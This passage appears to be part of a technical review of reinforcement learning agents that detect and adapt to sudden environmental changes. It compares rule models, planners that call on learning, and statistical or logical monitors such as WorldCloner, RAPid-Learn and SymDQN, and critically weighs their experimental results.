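The mixing ratio may explain much of WorldCloner's advantage. After an alarm, only 60 percent of its training steps are real. If simulated steps were as useful as real ones and nothing else about the system helped, it would recover 1/0.6, or 1.67, times as fast as PPO. The speedup in the safe-lava test was 139,000/83,000, also 1.67. The other two speedups, 2.3 and 1.9, were higher, but with three runs per method it's hard to know whether the excess is more than chance.

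By the same arithmetic, each method's count of policy updates is its recovery time in real steps multiplied by a fixed number. That number is 1 for PPO, 1/0.6 for WorldCloner, and about 720 for DreamerV2 in both tests where it recovered. The counts therefore add no separate evidence about how well each method adapts, but they do show how much more computation DreamerV2 needs. It made over 200 times as many updates as WorldCloner when the key changed and over 400 times as many when the lava became deadly. This difference matters when computing time is scarce. If each real step risks damaging a robot, the number of real steps matters more, and DreamerV2 did at least as well as WorldCloner on that measure in those two tests.

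The alarm probably contributed little to the advantage over PPO. It saved computation by letting WorldCloner stop training while nothing was wrong, but PPO never stopped learning and so could respond from the first step after the change. The developers did not test PPO with only simulated experience or with only an alarm, which would have separated the two effects.

Better exploration may work as well as adding a rule model. In the exploration experiments described earlier, PPO with NoisyNets recovered about as fast as WorldCloner when the key changed and when the lava became deadly, although the settings may have differed.

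Retraining the network seems to be the slowest part of recovery. In an empty grid, the rule learner reached nearly perfect predictions after about 2,000 steps, and a single observation can correct a rule. In some runs, WorldCloner found the new solution very early but couldn't follow it consistently. The rules may have contained most of what the agent needed long before its policy could use it. A planner could act on corrected rules immediately, whereas WorldCloner has to retrain its policy for hundreds of thousands of steps.

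### What the monitor was given

WorldCloner learned its rules from features that MiniGrid supplied: the type, colour and position of each object, the direction the agent faced, what it carried, and whether each door was locked. With those features, a yellow key differs from a blue one by a single value. The neural agents had to extract whatever information they needed through a convolutional network. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of rules from the benefit of clean, relevant features.

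The tasks were also short. *NovelGym* (2024) points out that they don't involve a complex sequence of operations, such as breaking objects for materials and crafting something from them.

Jonathan Balloch's dissertation, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, reports the same three tests with the same results, again from three runs. Balloch adds that setting the alarm at two failures was a compromise between false alarms and missed changes. The dissertation contains no test that separates detection from simulation. Balloch acknowledges that the rule learner has no performance guarantees and that the experiments covered only discrete, deterministic environments with structured features. A machine with complicated continuous motion might need very many interval rules.

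A later chapter moves to a richer environment, a simulated robot arm that picks up and places objects, but replaces the rules with a neural "concept bottleneck". Balloch trained one layer of DreamerV3 to represent named facts, mainly which objects were in the scene. After training on demonstrations of 90 tasks, the layer identified these facts with 91.9 percent average accuracy.

Agents trained with the named facts adapted more efficiently than otherwise similar agents when they had to grasp a different object or when another object blocked or unblocked the arm's path. They had no clear advantage when only the starting position of the arm or of the target object changed. This is some evidence that named facts can help a neural agent outside a grid, but little evidence about monitoring, because the system had no alarm and no explicit rules about the effects of actions.

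### Rules for changed rewards

WorldCloner assumes that the reward stays the same while the effects of actions change. In *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) studied the reverse case, which is closer to the grid experiments of 2006. They gave DreamerV3 a symbolic layer that predicts a few named properties, such as the agent's coordinates, and calculates the reward from those properties alone. If the goal moves, a person can replace the reward rule and let the agent retrain in simulation, without taking any steps in the real environment.

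The tests covered two-dimensional grids, three-dimensional rooms seen from the agent's position, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The experimenters ran each method three times. Agents trained with correct labels for the properties adapted almost immediately to every new goal. DreamerV3 usually failed, even after the experimenters relabelled its stored experience with the new rewards.

But these agents had a large advantage because the experimenters told them exactly what had changed. A monitor that had to discover a moved reward would first need to detect the anomaly and work out the new rule. Tamassia and colleagues also found that without labels, the layer could learn properties that were good enough for the original task but had the wrong meaning for the next one. In that case the experimenters had to relabel stored experience for these agents too, and the agents adapted in four of the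 five environments.

### Rule models for Atari games

Rule models have also moved from grids to video games. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, used a language model to write hundreds of small programs, each describing one regularity in a game. One might state that touching a skull kills the player, and another that pressing left on a platform moves the player left at a certain speed. The model of the game multiplies together the programs' predictions, each raised to the power of a learned weight:

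*p*(next state) ∝ *p*₁(next state)^θ₁ × *p*₂(next state)^θ₂ × …

The weights let the system weaken a rule gradually instead of splitting it. Suppose one program gives a 90 percent chance that a door will open and another gives 20 percent. With both weights at 1, the combined chance is 0.9 × 0.2 divided by (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), or 69 percent. If failed attempts lower the first program's weight to 0.2, the chance falls to 28 percent. The system removes programs whose weights become too small.

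The system built models of Pong and Montezuma's Revenge from a demonstration of under 1,000 frames for each game. Combined with a planner, it also coped with altered versions. In a Pong game with three balls and three opponents, it lost by about 14 points on average after at most 3,000 steps of training. PPO lost by about 19 after 100,000 steps but won by about 1 after 20 million. In both versions of Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must avoid hazards to reach a key, the planner collected the key, which PPO never did.

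Training inside the learned model also helped a neural policy. PPO that started this way needed 200,000 real steps to outperform a random agent, while ordinary PPO needed a million. This result supports the idea behind WorldCloner's simulated experience, and it comes from a much richer environment. But the agent was learning a game for the first time, not recovering from a change in one it had mastered.

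These rules were far less accurate than WorldCloner's. On randomly chosen frames from Montezuma's Revenge, the model predicted the complete next state correctly 31 percent of the time, although it got 76 percent of the individual properties of moving objects right. An alarm that went off after two failed predictions in a row would be almost useless, because the rules often mispredict the next state even when nothing has changed. A monitor would need to detect a rise in their failure rate.

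The system also needs a program that turns each screen into a list of objects. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to adapt that program by hand for each game, so testing the full set of Atari games was impractical. The system avoids the interval conditions that might be unwieldy in a complex world, but it still depends on someone to supply reliable symbols.

Some of WorldCloner's developers have since built an alarm that needs no rules or object lists. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023) used DreamerV2's predictions about its own internal description of the scene. In a familiar environment, the current image should only slightly change a prediction based on the agent's history. The alarm goes off when the change exceeds a limit that the model calculates for each image, so the designer doesn't have to choose a threshold.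 They tested it on altered grid worlds, Atari games and simulated robots. The policies stayed fixed, so the experiments measured detection but not recovery.

### Other rule models and the move to robots

Later systems address some of WorldCloner's weaknesses, though they often have no neural policy to retrain. The system in *One Life to Learn* (2025) uses a single episode of unguided exploration to learn weighted rules for environments with random outcomes. The agent in *Continual learning and refinement of causal models through dynamic predicate invention* (2026) revises its rules as soon as a prediction fails, then plans with them. Its tests used MiniHack, a set of dungeon games that still take place on a grid.

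Other work uses language models to supply or apply the rules. In *SCOPE* (2026), a model that handles text and images builds a symbolic description of a scene, and failed actions reveal missing facts and incorrect conditions. *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* (2026) combines learned rules with a small language model that predicts the results of actions in a simulated online shop. Using the rules to help rank possible actions raised the average reward over 100 shopping sessions, while the same procedure without rules brought no improvement. This comparison shows the effect of the rules more clearly than the WorldCloner experiments do, but it didn't include a change in how the shop worked.

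*Curiosity-Driven Imagination* (Lorang, Lu and Scheutz, 2025) reports the experiment most similar to WorldCloner's outside a grid world. A simulated robot arm had to put a can in a bin after changes such as a locked door blocking the way or a light going out. When an action failed, the system trained a new neural policy for it. As the arm explored, the system also learned rules describing what had to be true before an action and what became true afterwards.

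The system used these rules to plan a possible route to the goal, then rewarded the policy for reaching each stage. If the plan was to switch on the light, pick up the can and place it in the bin, the arm received a reward after each step instead of only at the end. At other times, it received the curiosity reward from ICM. Versions with only one of these two kinds of reward did worse overall.

In tests of five changes, with 10 runs each, the combined system had the highest final success rate on all five and adapted fastest on four. Reinforcement learning without a planner never succeeded within 500,000 steps. The combined system still needed tens of thousands of steps per change, and it relied on a supplied program to convert sensor readings into named facts. Lorang and colleagues also found that planning slowed as the arm learned more rules, a slowdown that was unlikely to show up in WorldCloner's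 small grids.

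## Experiments in which a planner calls on reinforcement learning

WorldCloner could correct a rule after a single observation, but it then spent up to a million steps retraining its whole policy. Another design avoids most of that retraining by having a symbolic planner run the task and using reinforcement learning only when a step in the plan stops working. In a crafting game modelled on Minecraft, one system of this kind took 1,300 to 37,300 steps on average to recover from changes. Two neural learners that had to adapt a policy for the whole task took 68,600 to 808,000 steps or never recovered. However, the planning system had large advantages, including a handwritten description of the task and a list of everything that was new.

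### How a planner detects a failed step

A planner works with operators, each of which describes an action by what must hold before it and what holds after it. In the crafting game, the agent has to make a pogo stick, which requires rubber. The operator for extracting rubber says roughly this:

- Before: the agent is holding a tree tap and facing a tree.
- After: the agent has one more unit of rubber.

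The planner chains operators so that the effects of earlier ones meet the conditions of later ones, until the chain reaches the goal. Each operator has an executor, a low-level policy that chooses the individual moves to carry it out. The executor can be an ordinary program or a trained network. A detector translates the raw state of the world into named facts, such as "the agent is facing a tree".

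This design needs little extra machinery for monitoring. After each executor finishes, the system checks whether the operator's effects hold. For example, if the agent has used the tap but has no more rubber than before, the operator has failed, and the system can identify which step of the plan to repair. The metacognitive monitors of 2006 could detect that rewards had changed, but they had no plan in which to locate the fault.

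Most of these systems respond after a single failure, so random outcomes would cause even more false alarms than under WorldCloner's two-failure rule.

### SPOTTER and the missing operator

Sarathy, Kasenberg and colleagues (2021) built *SPOTTER*, an early system of this kind that uses tabular Q-learners, and tested it on three MiniGrid puzzles. In the first, the agent fetches a key and unlocks a door. In the second, a ball blocks the door. The third has the same layout, but the agent has to reach a square in the room beyond.

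The planner can represent the fact that the ball is blocking the door, but it has no operator for moving the ball out of the way. It therefore finds no plan for the second puzzle, and the system starts learning:

1. The agent explores using low-level moves. As it reaches new situations, the planner checks whether it can now find a plan.
2. Eventually the agent happens to move the ball aside. The planner finds a plan from there: fetch the key, go to the door and unlock it.
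3. The system works backwards through this plan to find which facts must hold for it to succeed, such as the door being clear and the agent's hands being free. Those facts become a subgoal, and a separate Q-learner receives a reward of 1 for reaching it.
4. The system looks for sets of starting conditions from which the Q-learner's average value is above 0.9. It then writes a new operator with those conditions and the subgoal as its effect.

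A policy must be fast as well as reliable to pass the 0.9 threshold. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Sarathy and colleagues used, a policy that always reaches the subgoal in *n* moves has a value of 0.99ⁿ⁻¹, which is above 0.9 only if *n* is 11 or less. A perfectly reliable repair that needed 30 moves would have a value of about 0.75, so the system would reject it.

Over ten runs, SPOTTER learned to move the ball within the 20,000 episodes allowed for the second puzzle. It then solved the third without further learning, because the planner could use the new operator for a different goal. Three ordinary Q-learners took 800,000 to 1,000,000 episodes to converge. Two of them could use the same handwritten high-level actions as SPOTTER, so those actions alone don't explain its advantage.

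The new operator was less general than its symbolic description suggests, because its executor was a table of values for particular squares. Sarathy and colleagues note that the executor would fail if the door moved by even one square. They also found that ordinary Q-learning eventually overtakes SPOTTER on any single puzzle, because the fastest solution may not divide neatly into subgoals.

The system can also learn far more operators than it needs. When the experimenters let it continue for 50,000 episodes, the learner for a single subgoal generated 9,049 operators, all with the same policy and effects but different starting conditions. Later operators tended to be more general and made nearly all the earlier ones redundant. Waiting longer before adding an operator to the planner would therefore give better operators but would slow the first recovery.

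### RAPid-Learn and the rubber tree

SPOTTER starts learning mainly when the planner can't find a plan. *RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) studclies the case where the planner finds a plan that looks sound but no longer works. It also replaces the table with a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 24 units, and trains it with a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly instead of learning action values.

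The agent operates on a 12 by 12 grid with trees and a crafting table. To make a pogo stick, it breaks trees into logs, cuts the logs into planks, and turns some of the planks into sticks. It uses planks and a stick to make a tree tap, extracts rubber with the tap, and combines rubber, sticks and planks at the crafting table.

In the hardest change, ordinary trees stop giving rubber and a rubber tree appears. The agent must stand one square away from the rubber tree, place the tap next to it, and extract the rubber from there. The planner has no information about this change, so it produces its usual plan. The agent makes a tap, faces an ordinary tree, runs the operator for extracting rubber and gets nothing.

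RAPid-Learn then trains a new executor for that operator. In each training episode, the planner carries out the plan up to the failed step, and the learner takes over from there. The learner's goal is to reach any state from which the planner can finish the task. Such a state can satisfy the effects of the failed operator (here, having rubber) or those of a suitable later operator in the plan.

The second possibility matters when the old effect is no longer available. In another tested change, breaking a tree does nothing, but the agent can scrape planks directly from it. The agent can no longer get a log, but it doesn't need one, because the next step would only have turned the log into planks.

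The reward for each step is:

- 1,000 for reaching one of these states if the planner can find a plan from there to the goal
- −350 for reaching one of these states when no such plan exists
- −1 for any other step

The penalty of 350 discourages repairs that ruin the rest of the task. For example, if the agent turns too much of its wood into sticks, it can run out of the materials it needs for the pogo stick. The episode then ends with the penalty, which gives the learner an immediate signal that it has reached a dead end.

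### Exploring what is new

Goel and colleagues also used the planner's knowledge to guide exploration. They assumed the new objects and actions caused the failure, so the agent should try those first. At the start of some training episodes, the planner takes the agent to a randomly chosen new object. When the agent explores, it also favours new actions and the operator that has just failed.

They tested two ways of favouring actions. The uniform variant raises the chance of every favoured action equally. The UCB variant, named after the upper confidence bound used in bandit problems, adjusts the policy's rating of each action by

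*c* √(ln *t* / *N*)

where *t* is the current step and *N* is the number of times the agent has tried the action. It adds this amount for favoured actions and subtracts it for the rest. A third variant had no guidance and simply took random actions when exploring.

The published value of *c* is 0.0005, so in a 300-step episode the adjustment for an action the agent has already tried is at most about 0.001. This is too small to change the choice unless the policy rates two actions almost equally. If the agent has never tried an action, *N* is zero and the adjustment is infinite. The UCB rule may therefore do little more than make the agent try each new action early on.

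### Results on five changes

The two comparison methods also used neural networks. Both learned to make a pogo stick before the change and continued training after it. Policy reuse kept only the old policy, while actor-critic transfer, which used PPO, also kept the critic. The table gives the average number of steps each method took to adapt, with its success rate afterwards in brackets. Goel and colleagues ran each method ten times.

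| Change | UCB variant | Uniform variant | Random variant | Actor-critic transfer | Policy reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber comes only from a rubber tree with a tap placed beside it | 28,500 (0.95) | 32,800 (0.93) | 37,300 (0.91) | Did not converge | Did not converge |
| Breaking trees requires an axe, and the crafting table is on fire; axe and water already in the inventory | 4,020 (0.97) | 4,560 (0.97) | 6,930 (0.98) | 176,000 (0.93) | 808,000 (0.92) |
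| Breaking trees requires an axe, which the agent must find | 2,350 (0.95) | 1,300 (0.85) | 1,490 (0.84) | 98,000 (0.90) | 557,000 (0.92) |
| The crafting table is on fire, and the agent must find water | 8,610 (0.98) | 4,400 (0.99) | 5,120 (0.98) | 167,000 (0.90) | 790,000 (0.94) |
| Trees yield planks by scraping, not logs by breaking | 6,820 (0.86) | 2,010 (0.87) | 1,720 (0.96) | 68,600 (0.93) | 193,000 (0.94) |

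When the agent had to find an axe, the UCB variant adapted about 42 times as fast as actor-critic transfer and 237 times as fast as policy reuse. Goel and colleagues describe its advantage over both methods as two orders of magnitude. That is about right for policy reuse in most cases, but the UCB variant was 10 to 44 times as fast as actor-critic transfer, the stronger method.

The planner's guidance helped less than the design might suggest. After the rubber-tree change, the random variant was 8,800 steps slower on average, but this difference is smaller than its standard error (about 9,500). When the agent had to scrape planks, the random variant was four times as fast as the UCB variant and succeeded more often (0.96 against 0.86). A likely reason is that the guided variants favour the operator that has failed, in this case breaking trees, which no longer had any effect. There was also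 no new object for the agent to visit.

Guidance seems to matter more when the agent has to work out its own movements. In the main tests, the learner could use ready-made actions such as "approach the tree". Without those, a guided variant still learned to find the water and put out the fire, but the random variant did not.

### How fair the comparison was

RAPid-Learn had to learn only the broken step, because the planner handled everything before and after it. The learner received a reward as soon as it had made the rest of the task possible. The comparison methods had to adjust a single policy that covered the whole task. Reducing what must be learned is the main reason for using a planner, so the comparison is valid, but it measures the value of a correct task description as much as the value of a monitor. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that this description heavily favours RAPid-Learn.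 To compensate, they gave the comparison methods extra rewards for intermediate steps during their original training.

The step counts may also omit some of RAPid-Learn's experience. In the published algorithm, the step counter for each training episode starts after the planner brings the agent to the failed operator. If the reported figures follow the algorithm, they exclude the steps needed to gather wood and make a tap in each episode.

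The PPO agent was also at a disadvantage because its settings included no entropy bonus, which keeps a policy varied. Trained PPO agents are known to recover slowly when they explore too little, so a version with added noise might have narrowed the gap.

RAPid-Learn also gets the names of new objects and actions by comparing the lists from before and after the change, so it doesn't have to work out that a rubber tree has appeared. Many changes add no new names to these lists. If a door that opened with the yellow key now needs the blue one, both keys were there before, so the learner can favour only the operator that has just failed.

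The claims about final success rates are weaker than those about speed. For each change, Goel and colleagues compared the best of RAPid-Learn's three variants with the other methods, which favours RAPid-Learn. When the agent had to find an axe, the other two variants succeeded less often than either comparison method.

The paper also reports one statistical result incorrectly. In the plank-scraping test, it marks the difference from policy reuse (*p* = 0.0608) as significant, although its threshold is 0.05 and its text describes this test as an exception. The same row names the UCB variant, which did worse than policy reuse (0.86 against 0.94). Recalculating from the published averages and standard deviations gives 0.0608 for the random variant instead, so the UCB label is probably a mistake.

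RAPid-Learn also responds only when a plan fails, so it misses changes that leave the old solution working, as a monitor that tracks reward would. Goel and colleagues list helpful changes as future work, along with changing goals, worlds with random outcomes, and cases where no plan exists at the start.

### A larger system with several responses

RAPid-Learn always responds to a failed operator by learning a new executor, even when a simpler repair would do. *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds* (Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier system from the same laboratory. That system used explicit knowledge to detect and characterize changes, but it could get stuck when that knowledge was insufficient.

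Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, published in 2024, combined the two approaches. When an operator has only some of its expected effects, their system corrects the operator's description and makes a new plan. When it has no effect at all, the system can choose from several responses, depending on the operator:

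- correct the description and make a new plan
- repeat the action, in case the failure was a fluke
- look for a missing condition, such as holding a tool
- try other actions on the same object, or the same action on similar objects
- train a new executor with RAPid-Learn, if nothing else has worked

This comes closer to the assessment step of the metacognitive loop, since the response depends on how the operator failed. The system can also detect changes that don't break the plan, by comparing the predicted state of the world with the observed one. For example, if an unfamiliar character gives the agent a pogo stick, the system records this as a new operator, and the planner can use it next time.

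Two neural detectors supplement these checks. One learns to reconstruct familiar images and flags any image it reconstructs badly. The other learns how each kind of character normally behaves and flags unlikely actions.

### Who chose the changes

Goel and colleagues tested the system in Polycraft, a modified version of Minecraft where the agent trades with some characters and competes with another for materials. The tests used 288 changes, of which the developers knew 216 while they were building the system. A separate evaluation team kept the rest hidden from them. (Elsewhere, the paper gives the number shared with the developers as 36, perhaps counting related variants together.)

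Tufts University's *AI capable of handling the unexpected* identifies the evaluators as Eric Kildebeck and Stephen Goss of the University of Texas at Dallas, so people outside the development team chose the hidden changes. However, both evaluators also co-wrote the paper and helped build Polycraft's testing platform. This arrangement prevents developers from tuning their system to the hidden changes, but it isn't an independent replication.

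Tests on undisclosed changes were consistent with a wider research effort, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) programme Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON). Charles River Analytics' *Open-World AI* describes COLTRANE, a system the company developed for the programme with researchers at MIT to tackle evaluation problems set by DARPA. COLTRANE also combines symbolic and other forms of reasoning. DARPA helped to fund RAPid-Learn too, but in that study the developers chose the five changes.

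In Polycraft, each test consisted of 50 attempts at making a pogo stick. The world changed after the first 5 to 20 attempts and stayed changed. The evaluators ran three tests for each change, 864 in all. In the table, a correct detection means the agent reported a change only after it happened. A false alarm means it reported one too early.

| System | Tests with correct detection | Tests with a false alarm | Tasks completed after the change |
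|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic reasoning only | 83.3% | 3.2% | 64.4% |
| With the behaviour detector | 86.1% | 6.1% | 64.0% |
| With reinforcement learning | 84.7% | 2.3% | 66.6% |
| With both | 88.7% | 1.6% | 61.9% |

Reinforcement learning raised the share of completed tasks by only 2.2 percentage points, partly because the symbolic responses had already dealt with many of the changes and partly because the agent had limited time for each attempt. The gain was larger for changes in which events happened on their own, such as trees rotting and growing back, where completion rose from 48.8 to 56.7 percent. Each version of the system ran through the full set only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

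In a separate test, Goel and colleagues chose four changes that the symbolic responses couldn't handle. Adding reinforcement learning raised completion from 2 to 21 percent, 0 to 59 percent, 5 to 10 percent and 0 to 21 percent. These results show that the learner can solve problems that the rules can't, but the developers selected the changes to demonstrate this.

The learner sometimes found a solution that nobody had planned. One change introduced birch trees that gave no rubber, although oaks still did. The symbolic system tended to give up if its plan happened to involve a birch. The learner found a policy of chopping down all the birches, so the planner had only oaks to choose from.

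The version with both additions detected changes best but completed the fewest tasks. Goel and colleagues suggest that the two components trigger each other. The learner's exploration changes how other characters behave, the behaviour detector treats this as another change, and the agent then wastes time investigating it. The table's false-alarm rate doesn't include these alarms, because it counts only those raised before the real change.

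The behaviour detector raised false alarms in 3 of 150 attempts in which nothing had changed, or 2 percent. At that rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 attempts is 64 percent, and false alarms occurred in two of the three unchanged tests. The image detector did much worse on the hidden changes, wrongly flagging about 30 percent of normal attempts.

The main tables combine the known and hidden changes, so they don't show how much harder the hidden ones were. The evaluators also ran an ordinary planner that had no way of handling changes. The paper says this planner's performance fell significantly after the changes, but the tables omit its score, so they don't show how much of the 64.4 percent was due to the symbolic monitor.

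### Letting the learner hand back control

*Learning to Bridge the Gap* (Li, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) combines the two methods more simply, by giving the learner an extra action, CallPlanner, which hands control back to the planner. The planner makes a new plan and follows it until the agent reaches the goal, gets stuck again or runs out of time. The learner treats all of this as a single action and receives a reward of 1 if the agent reaches the goal.

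Suppose a robot has to switch on a light at the end of a corridor, and an unfamiliar door blocks its way. Opening the door takes two low-level actions. With the discount factor of 0.8 used in the experiments, opening it and then calling the planner gives a discounted reward of 0.8² = 0.64. If the robot instead finished the task without the planner, it would need eight moves and the switch after opening the door. The reward would then come on the eleventh action and be discounted to 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. Calling the planner before opening the door leaves the robot stuck. The learner therefore comes to prefer fixing the problem and immediately returning control to the planner.

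Unlike RAPid-Learn, this system uses neural value learning, with a form of deep Q-learning that estimates the value of each available skill. The monitor again checks the plan and reports that the robot is stuck when the conditions for the next operator don't hold. The learner considers only the nearest object that the robot can interact with, instead of a list of new objects.

Li and colleagues tested the method in three simulated environments: the corridor, a set of rooms with doors, and a coffee-making task in which the robot must rotate a jug before picking it up. They ran each test eight times. In the first two environments, the system learned to open doors in about 150 attempts of up to 100 steps each. A deep Q-learner without a planner needed far more attempts.

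After training, the robot could handle several doors in a row by switching back and forth between the planner and the learned policy. A version without the CallPlanner action learned to open a door but got stuck after the first one. It did well during training on the rooms only because the grids were small enough for it to learn the whole route.

This simplicity makes the reward sparse. RAPid-Learn rewards its learner for reaching any state from which the task can continue, while Li and colleagues reward theirs only at the goal. They acknowledge that their method could need much more experience in complex environments, and they didn't compare it directly with RAPid-Learn. Their robot also learns a single policy for all problems and looks only at the closest object, so it would probably struggle if something else caused the failure.

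### From a grid to a robot arm

In the robot-arm experiments described earlier, the curiosity-driven system outperformed RAPid-Learn, among other methods. Lorang and colleagues describe RAPid-Learn as a human-guided approach and report that most of the competing methods struggled to adapt quickly without human guidance. This suggests that the list of new objects and actions helped in the grid experiments.

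HyGOAL, a more recent competitor, adapted faster than the curiosity-driven system when a locked door blocked the way, and was equally successful. The curiosity-driven system has to encounter an event before it can include it in a plan, and unlocking the door rarely happened. Overall, though, the curiosity-driven system converged about 20 percent faster than HyGOAL.

Lorang and colleagues also had to deal with mistaken operators. Their system learns operators from limited experience, so a plan that looks promising may be impossible to carry out. If the policy's average reward stops improving, the system multiplies the cost of each operator in the current plan by 1.05, which gradually makes the planner favour other routes. If the reward improves, it divides those costs by 1.05. Doubling a cost takes 15 checks without progress, so a single bad result doesn't make the system abandon a plan.

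The arm faced each change separately and returned to its original skills before the next one. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether repairs would build up or interfere with one another over long use.

### Correcting the map without retraining

Some changes don't require a new low-level policy. If a corridor is blocked, a robot that can already walk only needs another route. Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026) tested this idea in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning with Incremental Knowledge for Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* by combining a symbolic map with a neural policy trained to reach nearby points in an empty maze.

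The planner initially assumes that every route is open. It chooses a path and sends the neural policy to the first point on it. If the policy can't get there, the system marks that move as blocked and plans again with D*, a path-finding algorithm designed for maps that change as the robot learns more. A failed move therefore works much like a failed operator, except that the system corrects the map and doesn't change the policy.

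Panda and colleagues compared this with RGL, which explores a maze and builds a complete graph of it before planning. Both methods used the same neural policy. The table gives the average number of steps to reach a goal in an unfamiliar maze, over 50 pairs of starting points and goals.

| Maze | Map corrected along the way | RGL |
|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 65 | 2,080 |
| Medium Maze | 148 | 10,412 |
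| Hard Maze | 209 | 17,456 |

RGL is at a disadvantage on a first trip because it is designed to explore once and then reach many goals. But the new method was slightly better in the long run too. In the hardest maze, it averaged 58 steps after visiting 75 goals, compared with 70 for RGL after completing its training. By then the new method had used about 4,700 steps in total, while RGL's training took 300,000. In a simulation of a four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze, the new method reached the goal in about 1,500 steps, compared with about 10,000 for RGL-style exploration.

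When the planner knew that the maze was one of three possibilities, a second algorithm could choose moves that would also reveal which maze it was in. This cut the average further, from 88 steps to 46. Without this knowledge, the second algorithm took about as many steps as D* but needed a minute of computation instead of a fraction of a second.

These experiments used unknown mazes, not mazes that changed after the agent had learned them, so they give only indirect evidence about recovery. They suggest that recovery can be very fast when the existing policy still works and only the map is wrong. If a robot's leg were damaged, the system could mark more and more moves as impossible, but it couldn't learn a new way to walk.

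The system would also overlook a wall that had disappeared, much as DreamerV2 overlooked the safe lava, because no move would fail.

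## Experiments with other monitors: written logic, statistics and learned confidence

WorldCloner and RAPid-Learn each combined explicit rules with an alarm and a special way of learning once the alarm went off, so their fast recoveries don't show how much the rules contributed. A monitor can also detect a change without symbols, by running a statistical test on prediction errors or by training a second neural network to evaluate the first. Comparing these designs gives some idea of whether the gain comes from the symbols, the detection or the response, although few of the experiments keep everything else the same.

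### Giving a neural learner updated facts

Badreddine and Spranger (2019), in *Injecting Prior Knowledge for Transfer Learning into Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, combined logic with deep Q-learning but used no alarm. They trained a deep Q-network on a 5 by 5 grid of circles, squares and crosses, where collecting some shapes earned a point and collecting others lost a point. Every 10 million steps, they changed either the colours or the rewards. In one reward change, circles went from good to bad and crosses from bad to good, much like the swapped corners in the 2006 experiment.

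The experimenters compared three versions of the agent. The first saw only the image. The second also received maps from pretrained object detectors showing where each kind of shape was. The third received additional maps of where to go and what to avoid, which a logic program derived from written rules such as "an object is a circle if and only if the agent should go to it". When the rewards changed, the experimenters rewrote the rules.

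Over five runs of each version, the image-only agent had to relearn the task after almost every change. The shape maps helped when only the colours changed, but not when the rewards did. When the rewards changed, the rules helped the agent learn faster, and its performance dropped less each time as it came to rely on the "go to" map.

A deep Q-learner can therefore use correct facts about a change well. But people noticed each change and supplied the new facts, which would be the hard part for a monitor. The network also received the facts as numbers on a grid, so a simple program that marked the good squares would probably have worked as well as the logic.

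Badreddine and Spranger also tried resetting the exploration rate after each change. When only the colours changed, the reset hindered the agents that had learned to use the shape maps, since what they had learned still applied. For changes in reward, the published account is inconsistent about which agents the reset helped.

### SymDQN

*SymDQN* (Amador and Gierasimczuk, 2025) used the same grid but trained the logic together with the learner. It added Logic Tensor Networks, a framework that turns logical formulas into training targets, to a dueling deep Q-network. The dueling network estimates how good the current state is and how the available actions compare, then combines the two estimates into action values.

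In this framework, a statement can be partly true. Suppose a network gives "this is a circle" a truth value of 0.9 and "this is a square" a value of 0.3. The statement that the object is both then has a value of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the rule that nothing is both has a value of 0.73. Training pushes the rule's value towards 1 by making the network favour one label.

SymDQN adds four components to the dueling network:

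- The shape recognizer divides the image into 25 squares and learns to label what is in them. Its rules require every shape to have a label, no shape to have two, and different shapes to have different labels.
- The reward predictor learns the immediate reward for collecting each shape.
- The action reasoner adds a rule that an action with a higher predicted immediate reward should also have a higher action value.
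- The action filter rules out moves whose predicted immediate reward is well below the best one available. It operates only when the agent is acting, not during training.

Amador and Gierasimczuk tested five versions and ran each one five times. The table shows the average share of the available reward that each version earned after 50 and 250 rounds of training, and the share of harmful objects it still collected at the end.

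| Version | Reward after 50 rounds | Reward after 250 rounds | Harmful objects collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling network alone | 0.24 | 0.64 | 10% |
| With recognizer and predictor | 0.43 | 0.66 | 8% |
| With recognizer, predictor and reasoner | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0% |
| With recognizer, predictor and filter | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0% |
| With all four components | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0% |

The recognizer and predictor made early learning much faster but added only 0.02 to the final score. The filter provided most of the lasting gain. The reasoner made the agent perform worse than the plain network, probably because its rule treats immediate reward as a guide to long-term value. For example, crossing a row of harmful objects is worthwhile if many good ones lie beyond it, but the rule pushes the agent to stay where it is.

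The environment did not change during the experiment, so crosses were always worth 1, circles −1 and squares 0. SymDQN might adapt quickly if crosses became harmful, because its predictor would only have to correct the value of one shape. But if circles became valuable, the filter would stop the agent from collecting one and discovering the change. The hidden reward in the 2006 grid posed the same problem, but it is worse here because a rule blocks even accidental discoveries.

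### A temporal-logic monitor that changes the reward

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements on measurements over time, such as "the car always stays within 1 metre of its target position". It also gives each requirement a safety margin. A car 0.4 metres from the target has a margin of 0.6, and a car 1.2 metres away has a margin of −0.2, where the negative value means the car has violated the requirement.

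Mustafa, Mazouchi and colleagues (2021), in *Assured Learning-enabled Autonomy*, built a monitor that learns to predict these margins. It intervenes when its predictions have been wrong for some time and the situation no longer resembles any known to be safe. It then searches for new reward function weights, keeping them as close to the old ones as safety allows. A lower-level reinforcement learner computes a policy for the new reward from data it has already recorded. The logical formula defines what counts as safe, but a learned statistical prediction triggers the intervention, so even this monitor is only partly symbolic.

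The only test was a simulated lane change at 16 metres per second. The car's handling changed four seconds in, just as it had to move to the other lane. With the original weights, the car wavered and left the lane. The monitor raised the weight on the car's sideways position from 10 to about 96 and lowered the others, and the car completed the lane change.

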